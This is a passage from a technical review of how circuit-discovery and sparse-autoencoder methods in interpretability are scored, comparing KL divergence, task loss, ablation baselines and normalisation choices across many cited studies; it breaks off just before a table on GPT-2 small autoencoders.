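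In the largest model, two circuits from the same condition shared on average only 38.5% of their combined edges. They still performed the same function, since circuits from one condition mostly worked on the other conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Low overlap with a reference circuit is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is wrong.

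### Searches that estimate effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, measured on the normal run.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) doesn't work with KL divergence. On the undisturbed run, the model's output is identical to the output it is compared with, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its slope is zero in every direction. EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) avoid this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* with a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the slope over five points between the corrupted input and the normal one. The slope is not zero at the blended points.

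Hanna and colleagues tested circuits by how much of the model's performance they kept, not by overlap with earlier circuits. Their score rescales task performance in the same way as logit difference recovered, so that the full model scores 0 on corrupted inputs and 1 on normal ones. On six tasks for GPT-2 small, they looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85.

On the Mary and John task, circuits from exact patching of each edge quickly reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. The gap appeared when the search used logit difference but not KL divergence. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, but the other methods' circuits were not. Both EAP and EAP-IG find most of the components in hand-found circuits, so measuring overlap with those circuits would not have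 revealed the difference.

Hanna and colleagues chose edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects. They note that choosing the edges with the most positive effects would give a circuit that performs better, but would leave out important components that hurt performance. So even with a task metric, a researcher can choose whether to look for a circuit that performs well or one that behaves like the model.

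The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares circuit-finding methods on common tasks. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on it. In their own experiments, however, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC's circuits of the same sizes recovered 79–99%. They built the EAP-IG circuits from the highest-scoring edges, which may not connect into a working path from input to output. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search instead, because taking the top edges gave less faithful circuits.

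### One circuit with many scores

A published circuit can get very different scores from the same metric. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reviews seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same procedure. It argues that no single procedure is correct, because each one gives the circuit a different task. It also describes work by Zhang and Nanda (2024), who compared logit difference against probability as the metric, resampling against added noise, and ablating one layer against ablating several. They then recommended best practices.

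Wang and colleagues found that their circuit for sentences about Mary and John recovered 87% of the logit difference, but later tests showed that this score depends on the ablation method. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. The version that matches the hypothesis best, which ablates edges and follows the token positions the hypothesis specifies, gave a median well above 100%. Ablating every token position gave lower scores, and so did resampling instead of mean ablation. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

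The percentage also depends on whether the averaging or the division comes first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher percentages. For example, if the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 98%, while the average of the ratios is 538%. The second figure is so high because the model barely prefers either name on the second prompt, which makes the ratio there 1,000%.

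Papers still differ in how they normalise performance. Hanna and colleagues normalise performance on the whole dataset. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025), which compares how models handle the same task in text and in images, uses a formula from the MIB paper that normalises each prompt separately and then averages the results. A circuit scores 0 on a prompt if its logit difference equals the one obtained by ablating every component. Nikankin and colleagues say that the score usually falls between 0 and 1, and they accept the smallest circuit that scores above 0.8. If ablating everything hardly changes the logit difference on a prompt, the denominator is small and the prompt's score can be very large, so a few such prompts could push a circuit's average over the threshold.

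Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the level of evaluation. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected. In a source-level test, any component with at least one selected edge can send its normal output along all its edges, including those outside the circuit. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit that looks almost perfect in a source-level test can be almost useless in an edge-level test.

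Edge-level testing lowered the scores in the Pythia models but raised them for the Mary and John circuit. The different metrics may explain this, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's if a stricter ablation cuts off components that oppose the right answer.

### Averages and single prompts

The Mary and John circuit also gives evidence on whether gains and harms offset each other in a trained model. The middle half of its scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can produce these outliers, as in the example above, but they don't explain the wide middle range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* concludes that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts,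 and recommends also reporting the worst case.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, score circuits in a way that prevents this cancellation:

faithfulness = E[ | s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y) |² ]

Here M is the model, C is the circuit, y is the correct answer, and s is the task score, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A lower value is better. Like the per-input loss difference, the score requires labels and adds up changes in either direction.

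Shi and colleagues then defined three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. With their tolerance, the circuit may win on anywhere from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

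Of six published circuits, the two in compiled transformers passed everything. The four in trained models did not.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (copying a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

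The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, but not by how much, so a circuit that is far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the rest would pass. All four circuits from trained models failed even this lenient test. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

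The failed circuits for Mary and John and for Greater-Than were still more faithful, by the squared score, than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. They also contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit and 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on the score.

On the same two tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with those from corrupted prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

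A worst-case test is stricter than an average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso search for the inputs on which a circuit's outputs are furthest from the model's in KL divergence. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the Mary and John circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs. Even an average KL divergence can hide such failures if they affect few prompts.

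A metric that uses only one task's prompts cannot show whether a circuit is specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined whether circuits are task-specific, using six tasks, from addition to science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP layers with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in accuracy.

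The circuits were consistent, since a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's components belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With a second method for scoring components, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which many tasks need. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but less consistent, with only 3.9% of a typical prompt's neurons belonging to the task's circuit.

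### Comparing KL divergences between tasks and models

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a value of 0.5 nats may be poor on one task and good on another. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a model on ten string-editing operations, such as copying and reversing, and ran the circuit for one operation on the others. They judged KL divergence unsuitable for comparing tasks and reported a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This measure averages the KL divergence from each of two distributions to their midpoint and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

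In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.28 and the KL divergence is 0.832 nats. With 0.999 and 0.001, they are 0.99 and 6.9 nats. If the disturbed probability then falls to one in a million, the KL divergence doubles to 13.8 nats, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at 0.99. Because the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 1, it is easier to compare across tasks, but it barely distinguishes a wrong output from an extremely confident wrong output.

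The "echo" operation copies a string and repeats its last symbol, so its output is the same as that of "copy" until the end. On a string of nine symbols, a copy circuit could match the model perfectly on the first nine tokens and be completely wrong on the tenth, for an average score of 0.9. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also reported a second score that includes only the positions where the two operations require different tokens.

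KL divergence also becomes unreliable when a model is nearly certain of its answers. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) found this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which studies whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They compared the answer distribution with and without direct access to the prompt. In a model trained to repair code, the KL divergence depended strongly on the model's uncertainty about its answer but didn't rise or fall steadily with it. A gradient-based measure varied much more smoothly.

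Their study isn't about circuits, but circuit searches often use tasks that the model solves with high confidence, and a few failures there can dominate the average. If 99 inputs have a divergence of 0.01 nats and one has 13.8 nats, the average is 0.15 nats.

Model size also affects what a KL value means. In the Pythia experiments, the search settings for the smallest model gave a circuit with a divergence of 0.24 nats, and those for the largest gave one with 0.50 nats. Yet all of the largest model's circuits recovered at least 80% of its accuracy, while two of the smallest model's 15 circuits recovered 73–76%. The smallest model got 30–67% of the answers right, depending on how common the words were. It was probably less certain than the largest model, which leaves less room for a large divergence.

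### Which model the circuit should match

Most searches keep the model's weights fixed, so there is only one original model to compare with. *Circuit Condensation* changes the weights during the search. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining edges, starting with the least important, and then trains an adapter (a small set of additional weights) to bring the circuit's outputs back towards the original model's. A round's changes are kept only if accuracy on the task stays within 0.05 of the full model's and performance on other text barely falls. Across four tasks and eight models, its circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found with fixed weights.

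The procedure trains the adapter to minimize KL divergence from the original model's outputs and uses accuracy to decide when to stop. Training on the correct labels would let the adapter relearn the task through the remaining edges, and the small circuit would then no longer describe the original computation. Matching the original outputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a rerouted computation can produce the same outputs.

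After training, there are two full models, the original and the one with the adapter. The paper describes its KL divergence metric as using the adapted model as the reference, but its results present the median of 0.215 nats as closeness to the original. The two references can give different KL values. The adapted model's accuracy differs from the original's by a median of 0.000, but their outputs may still differ. Because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, a circuit close to the adapted model could also be far from the original even if the two full models are close to each other.

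The paper also compares the condensed circuits with the original model directly, and the two gave the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples. The condensed circuits were better than fixed-weight circuits with the same number of edges at predicting which examples the original model would get wrong. Their median scores were 0.894 and 0.645, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the condensed circuit scored higher in 10 of the 11 cases that allowed a comparison. Choosing a circuit only for its accuracy would not favor one that reproduces those errors.

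## Circuits optimised for low task loss

ACDC and the gradient-based searches estimate what each edge contributes and cut the edges that matter least. Other methods give every part of the network an on–off switch, called a mask, and train all the masks together. If the masks are trained for low task loss, they can select any combination of parts that lowers the loss, including combinations that the original model never relies on.

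### Pruning weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, and set the rest to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can follow one by one.

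To look for circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which a piece of code has two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

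Switching a node off fixes its activation at its mean over the pretraining data. Gao and colleagues train the masks to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where the task loss is the cross-entropy against the correct continuation and λ is the price of a node. They tune λ separately for each task, starting from 0.0001, a price at which removing a node pays off if it raises the loss by less than 0.0001 nats. They then keep just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right continuation. Guessing between the two gives a loss of 0.69. Because the finished circuits often have badly calibrated probabilities, they also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, and say it is unclear whether this is principled.

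This objective does not use the original model's outputs, and the target of 0.15 does not depend on the original model's own loss. At any given target, circuits in the weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on general code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Gao and colleagues also ablated each circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact, and the task loss rose sharply. The original model therefore depends on those nodes, though it may use them differently from the pruned circuit.

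A more demanding check tested one circuit on new inputs. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text to decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. If the unpruned model works the same way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A search for low loss gives no reason to expect this error, so the successful prediction is good evidence for the circuit. The team chose this circuit and two others for their apparent simplicity, and studied each by hand for about a day.

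Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, under which an omitted node could take any value it has on real data. They did not swap in activations from the other prompt of a matched pair because the swap hides whatever the two prompts share. In a task about the type of a variable, for example, both prompts use the same variable name, so a swap would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

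They also argue that mean ablation has little downside, because pushing activations out of their normal range should harm performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but training favours masks for which the disruption happens to help.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

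- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name ("when leo ran to the beach, he")
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names ("when leo went to the shop, mia urged him")
- choosing between a full stop and a question mark

The weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference in size was smaller.

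Drori then replaced the labels of the first task with nonsense. After a male name the correct next word became "is", and after a female name it became "when", as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 0.95 for the nonsense label. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher with only one task and one circuit wouldn't know what size to expect.

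A network can contain such a circuit by accident. Suppose 30 nodes respond to the gender of the name, and each also happens to shift the logit difference between "when" and "is" by 0.1 toward the correct word. Together they shift it by 3, which gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 against the other. In the original model, other nodes offset this effect, but pruning removes them. Drori also cites earlier studies in which masking alone made image networks with random weights perform well.

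Either output distance or the loss gap, measured on the same prompts, would have exposed the nonsense circuit. If the original model gives the nonsense word a probability of 0.001 and the circuit gives it 0.95, the KL divergence is at least 2.98 nats, and the original model's loss on the nonsense labels is 6.9 nats. The search went wrong because it minimised the circuit's loss without comparing it with the original model's loss.

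### The right answer by another route

In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token of the pronoun prompt to the name. The pruned circuit for the real pronoun task uses the same head but keeps none of the nodes that feed its queries and keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so the average over all tokens carries little except the name. Drori says this mechanism was not available to the original model.

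Measuring output distance on these prompts would probably not have revealed the difference, because both mechanisms lead to the same pronoun and a search that minimised output distance could keep the same nodes. Comparing the head's attention patterns in the two models does reveal it. Prompts with a second name might too, because a head that attends equally to every token can't select the relevant name.

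Some individual nodes also play different roles in the circuits than in the original model. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node indicates the gender of the first name, and the circuit uses it to lower the score of "him". In the original model, that node's activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name. In a circuit for the punctuation task, a node separates questions from statements, which it doesn't do in the original model. Another node changed less. It is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the original model, so it seems to make the same distinction in both, with the zero point moved.

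No metric computed on outputs can rule out such changes. Ruling them out requires comparing each node's activation in the circuit with its activation in the original model on the same input. A strict comparison would also penalise harmless shifts of the zero point.

As a different internal check, Drori found the 20 or so nodes whose ablation raised the original model's task loss most and counted how many of them each circuit contained. All the circuits scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had no readable activation pattern, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. The low scores are therefore hard to interpret.

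### A rule that fits only the pruning prompts

For the two-name task, Drori pruned on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right pronoun on all of them: match the first name, or take the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The original model's average probability of the right pronoun was 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must mostly match the first name.

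Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second name. The same settings produced circuits that behave in opposite ways on prompts outside the pruning set.

The threshold may also have favoured circuits that outperform the original model. An average probability of 0.89 implies a loss of at least 0.117, and the loss is higher if the probability varies across prompts. The original model's loss on these prompts could therefore be above 0.15.

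Output distance would probably not have separated the two rules on the pruning prompts. A circuit with the wrong rule can give the right pronoun about the same probability as the original model, in which case the distance would reflect only how the original model's confidence varies between prompts. Either metric would reveal the error on same-gender prompts. If the circuit gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.11 where the original gives 0.81, the loss rises from 0.2 to 2.2 nats and the KL divergence is 1.3 nats.

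Researchers can address this failure by using a wider set of inputs. Output distance makes such a set easier to build because it needs no labels, so the set can include prompts that have no clear right answer. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* considers the extreme case of a single input, on which a circuit may agree with the model while computing a vastly different function. Adding edges can even bring the circuit's overall function closer to the model's while moving its output on that input further away.

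### The layer-normalisation loophole

Layer normalisation may partly explain why such small circuits reach such low losses. It rescales activations to a standard size before the next part of the network uses them. Suppose ten nodes in the original model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right word, and the rest of the network adds unrelated activations of size 10 in other directions. After rescaling to length 1, the useful part is about 0.1. If a circuit keeps one of the ten nodes and sets everything else to zero, only that node's 0.1 remains, and rescaling raises it to 1. The one node then has ten times the effect that all ten had in the original model.

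Drori found that the activations entering the final normalisation were smaller in the pruned model than in the original. To stop the normalisation from compensating for this, Drori ran the original model on each batch, saved the factors by which it rescaled its activations, and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the single node's contribution would then be 0.01, a tenth of the original. With this change, the circuits were much larger at any given loss.

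On the two-name task, fixing the factors produced circuits that did better on same-gender prompts than those from ordinary pruning in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one. Drori still thinks researchers should fix the factors, but concludes that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The comparison is uncertain because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

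Using output distance instead would only partly prevent a search from exploiting the rescaling. Output distance penalises a circuit for being more confident than the original model, which a low-loss objective rewards. But a search that minimised output distance could still use the rescaling to make a circuit of a few nodes exactly as confident as the original model.

Zero ablation probably widens the loophole, since replacing nodes with their means would leave more of the original activation in place. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits at a given loss. In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the simple pronoun task. Li and Janson likewise report that optimal ablation finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. A loophole would produce the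 same improvement, so a smaller circuit doesn't by itself show that one kind of ablation is more faithful than another.

### Replies and later work

Drori criticises the pruning algorithm but leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, pruning for it, and then checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits.

In one reply, a commenter who referred to "our experiments", apparently those of Gao and colleagues, thought the evidence was very clear that nodes and attention patterns change. The commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite, and wanted to see the results for models trained without layer normalisation.

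Another commenter had seen similar behaviour when pruning graphs built from components of a model's weights. They thought that ablating all but a few nodes in a very large graph can produce almost any result, because the search can choose ablations whose effects cancel. They recommended random or adversarially chosen ablations of the omitted nodes.

A third commenter asked whether the masked random networks were just an example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own. The commenter wrote that someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will find a usable screw, but that we can still learn about a screw's purpose from its shape. Drori replied that the hypothesis is about subnetworks that researchers then train, whereas the studies cited in the post did no such training, and the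 commenter accepted the correction.

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the same kind of model without searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and used KL divergence to find the positions in a text where the outputs changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters. To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured the average loss:

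recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the loss, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the positions. It also had to hold up on new text. By this standard, 15.0% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70m.

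These figures support weight-sparse training independently of the pruned circuits, because nobody searched for a combination of ablations with a low loss. However, the scoring step uses average loss, so cancellation can bring the denominator of the recovery formula close to zero. Recoveries above 100% occur when net effects are very small, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat them as unreliable.

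### Edge Pruning and DiscoGP

Mask training doesn't have to aim at the correct answers. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put masks on edges and minimise the KL divergence from the full model's outputs to the circuit's, with a limit on the number of edges. During training, a mask z between 0 and 1 blends two activations:

z × (activation on the normal prompt) + (1 − z) × (activation on a corrupted prompt)

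At the end of the search, every mask becomes 0 or 1. The objective contains no labels, so a researcher can't obtain a nonsense circuit by supplying nonsense answers. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested circuits on prompts that the search hadn't used.

On a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates, they removed 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges using 200 prompts. The resulting circuit's output was 0.25 nats from the full model's, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's circuit and 3.47 for EAP's. Picking one of the two names at random gives 0.69 nats.

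"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" also applies its method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on the task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges had an accuracy of 79.25%, against 82% for the full model, but gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts. If both always answer true or false, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so on about 6.4% of all prompts only the model was right, and on about 3.6% only the circuit was. These differences partly cancel, which is why accuracy fell by only 2.75 percentage points.

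Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object to KL divergence because it also penalises a circuit for differences that are irrelevant to its task. Their method, DiscoGP, trains masks on weights and edges together to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

- the log loss of the circuit, with the original model's own answer as the label
- the distance from guessing of the network that remains when the circuit is removed, measured as a cross-entropy against equal probabilities for all answers
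- the share of weights and edges kept

On prompts that the original model gets right, the first term is the ordinary task loss. On the others, it rewards the circuit for making the same mistake. It doesn't reward matching the original model's confidence, because it keeps falling as the circuit's probability for the original model's answer approaches 1, whatever probability the original model gave that answer.

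The second term trains the circuit to pass a deletion test, so passing shows only that a DiscoGP circuit has met its training objective. Passing was informative in Gao and colleagues' work because they did not optimise for their deletion test.

DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros because Yu and colleagues think that swapped activations leak information about the prompt. On the Mary and John task, an edge's activations on a normal prompt and on its corrupted version had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. This similarity doesn't measure how much information about the answer leaks, since the small remaining difference may be what identifies the name. With zeros in place of removed edges, ACDC's circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time, and DiscoGP's always did. But ACDC had selected its circuit using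 swapped activations, so its low score partly reflects the change of ablation.

| Method | Objective, apart from size | Value for removed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Loss on the correct answer | Mean |
| Drori's version of it | Loss on the correct answer | Zero |
| Edge Pruning | KL divergence from the original model | Activation from a corrupted prompt |
| DiscoGP | Loss on the original model's answer, and guessing without the circuit | Zero |

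Some methods combine the objectives. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds to the KL divergence a penalty that is zero only when the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by a set margin. When the original model's own margin is smaller, the two terms conflict, because a circuit that matches the model's output exactly is still penalised.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) compared the objectives by running Edge Pruning several times with KL divergence and several times with DiscoGP's task loss. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

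| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Task loss | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Mary and John | KL divergence | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task loss | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

Optimising for task loss gave smaller and more accurate circuits than optimising for KL divergence, but they varied far more between runs. The size of the KL circuits doesn't explain their greater overlap, since random circuits of the same size would have an overlap of less than 0.06. Chen and colleagues think the KL method only seems stable, because matching the whole vocabulary makes the search keep edges that have little to do with the task. Alternatively, the KL circuits may overlap more because there are fewer ways to satisfy a stricter target. The higher accuracy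 of the task-loss circuits is an advantage only if the original model is equally accurate.

Using DiscoGP with an added penalty for reusing edges, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that overlapped by only 4.1% and both always chose the right name in the Mary and John task. They also found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

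Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover. In the three-edge circuit the head has no query or key inputs, so it attends equally to every position. The circuit may succeed because the head lowers the score of the repeated name twice and that of the other name once, which leaves the right name ahead. If so, the circuit gets its answers from a head that works against them in the original model. Accuracy doesn't show this, but a test of output distance over the whole vocabulary would very probably reject the circuit, because three edges can hardly reproduce the model's predictions for all the other tokens.

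## Replacement models scored both ways

The circuits in the last two sections each cover one narrow task. Other methods replace a layer of the network, or all of its weight matrices, with simpler parts. Researchers run the altered model on ordinary text and score it with both expected loss and output distance. Because the text is varied, a replacement can't score well by fitting a quirk of one prompt template, but it can still match the original's predictions by computing them differently.

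### Sparse autoencoders and the zero-ablation baseline

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation at one place in the network from a small number of learned directions, called features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the reconstruction as

x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

x is the activation, x₀ is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on this input. There are many more features than activation dimensions, but nearly all of the strengths are zero on any one input. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

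This objective doesn't measure how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions, so researchers test that separately. They replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the later layers as usual, and compute the loss recovered. The 0% point is usually the loss after setting the activation to zero, whereas Redwood Research used the loss with shuffled labels.

Zero ablation is a very lenient baseline when the activation comes from the residual stream, because it deletes everything the earlier layers have passed on. If the original loss is 2.0 nats, the autoencoder raises it to 2.2, and zero ablation raises it to 13, the loss recovered is 98.2%. With a gentler ablation that raised the loss only to 4, the same autoencoder would score 90%.

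In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, into GPT-4 to reconstruct activations five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero-ablation baseline, but the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They attribute the high percentage to zero ablation, which does so much damage that even a very poor account of the behaviour can score well.

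"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" proposed a compute figure as a more natural measure, which later work calls pretraining compute recovered. It is the share of the original model's training compute that had been used when that model's loss equalled the altered model's loss. The measure needs no ablation baseline, and it reflects how much compute small improvements take late in training. But like any measure based on average loss, it can't show whether the altered model makes the same predictions as the original.

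Papers from 2026 still use different baselines. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses zero ablation, so a negative score means the reconstruction is worse than zeroing the activation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation, on the grounds that zeros can disrupt the network's encoding of token positions and inflate the apparent effect of the ablation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the increase in loss without rescaling it. The increase ranges from 0.08 to 0.24 nats for standard autoencoders in nine models.

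*C²R* (2026), which tests a change to autoencoder training, interprets a value of 1 or more as a loss no higher than the original model's. An autoencoder that improved the model's predictions would therefore score at least 1, even though it is meant to preserve them. The paper also reports a separate score based on KL divergence, which would count such an improvement as a departure from the original.

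### What good scores leave open

Loss and KL divergence often give similar results for autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active features, both the increase in loss and the KL divergence closely followed the reconstruction error as they varied the size of the autoencoder. The two metrics also share most of their weaknesses.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. They regard a good trade-off between loss recovered and the number of active features as necessary but not sufficient. An infinitely wide autoencoder could give every activation its own feature and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input. Its loss gap and output distance would both be zero, but it would explain nothing.

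Their results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality, came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered when fewer than 100 features were active. But they did best on five of the eight metrics, including tests of whether separate concepts have separate features. Wider autoencoders generally recovered more of the loss but had more absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them.

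*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions that have some parameters frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A version whose random directions could be adjusted slightly closely matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained autoencoders of a standard design. A good score on either metric therefore doesn't establish that the learned directions are the ones the network uses.

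### Training on KL divergence

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to the training objective. Squared error on activations rewards features for the size of what they reconstruct, not for their effect on the output, so an autoencoder can devote many of its features to patterns in the data that the network hardly uses.

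Braun and colleagues instead insert the autoencoder into the frozen network and minimise an output distance, the KL divergence between the original outputs and the new ones, along with the usual sparsity penalty. This objective, like Edge Pruning's, uses no labels. They evaluate the autoencoder by expected loss, measured as the increase in cross-entropy.

They anticipate the objection that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise a proxy for that directly, either the change in loss or the KL divergence.

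The table compares three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, whose own loss was 3.139 nats.

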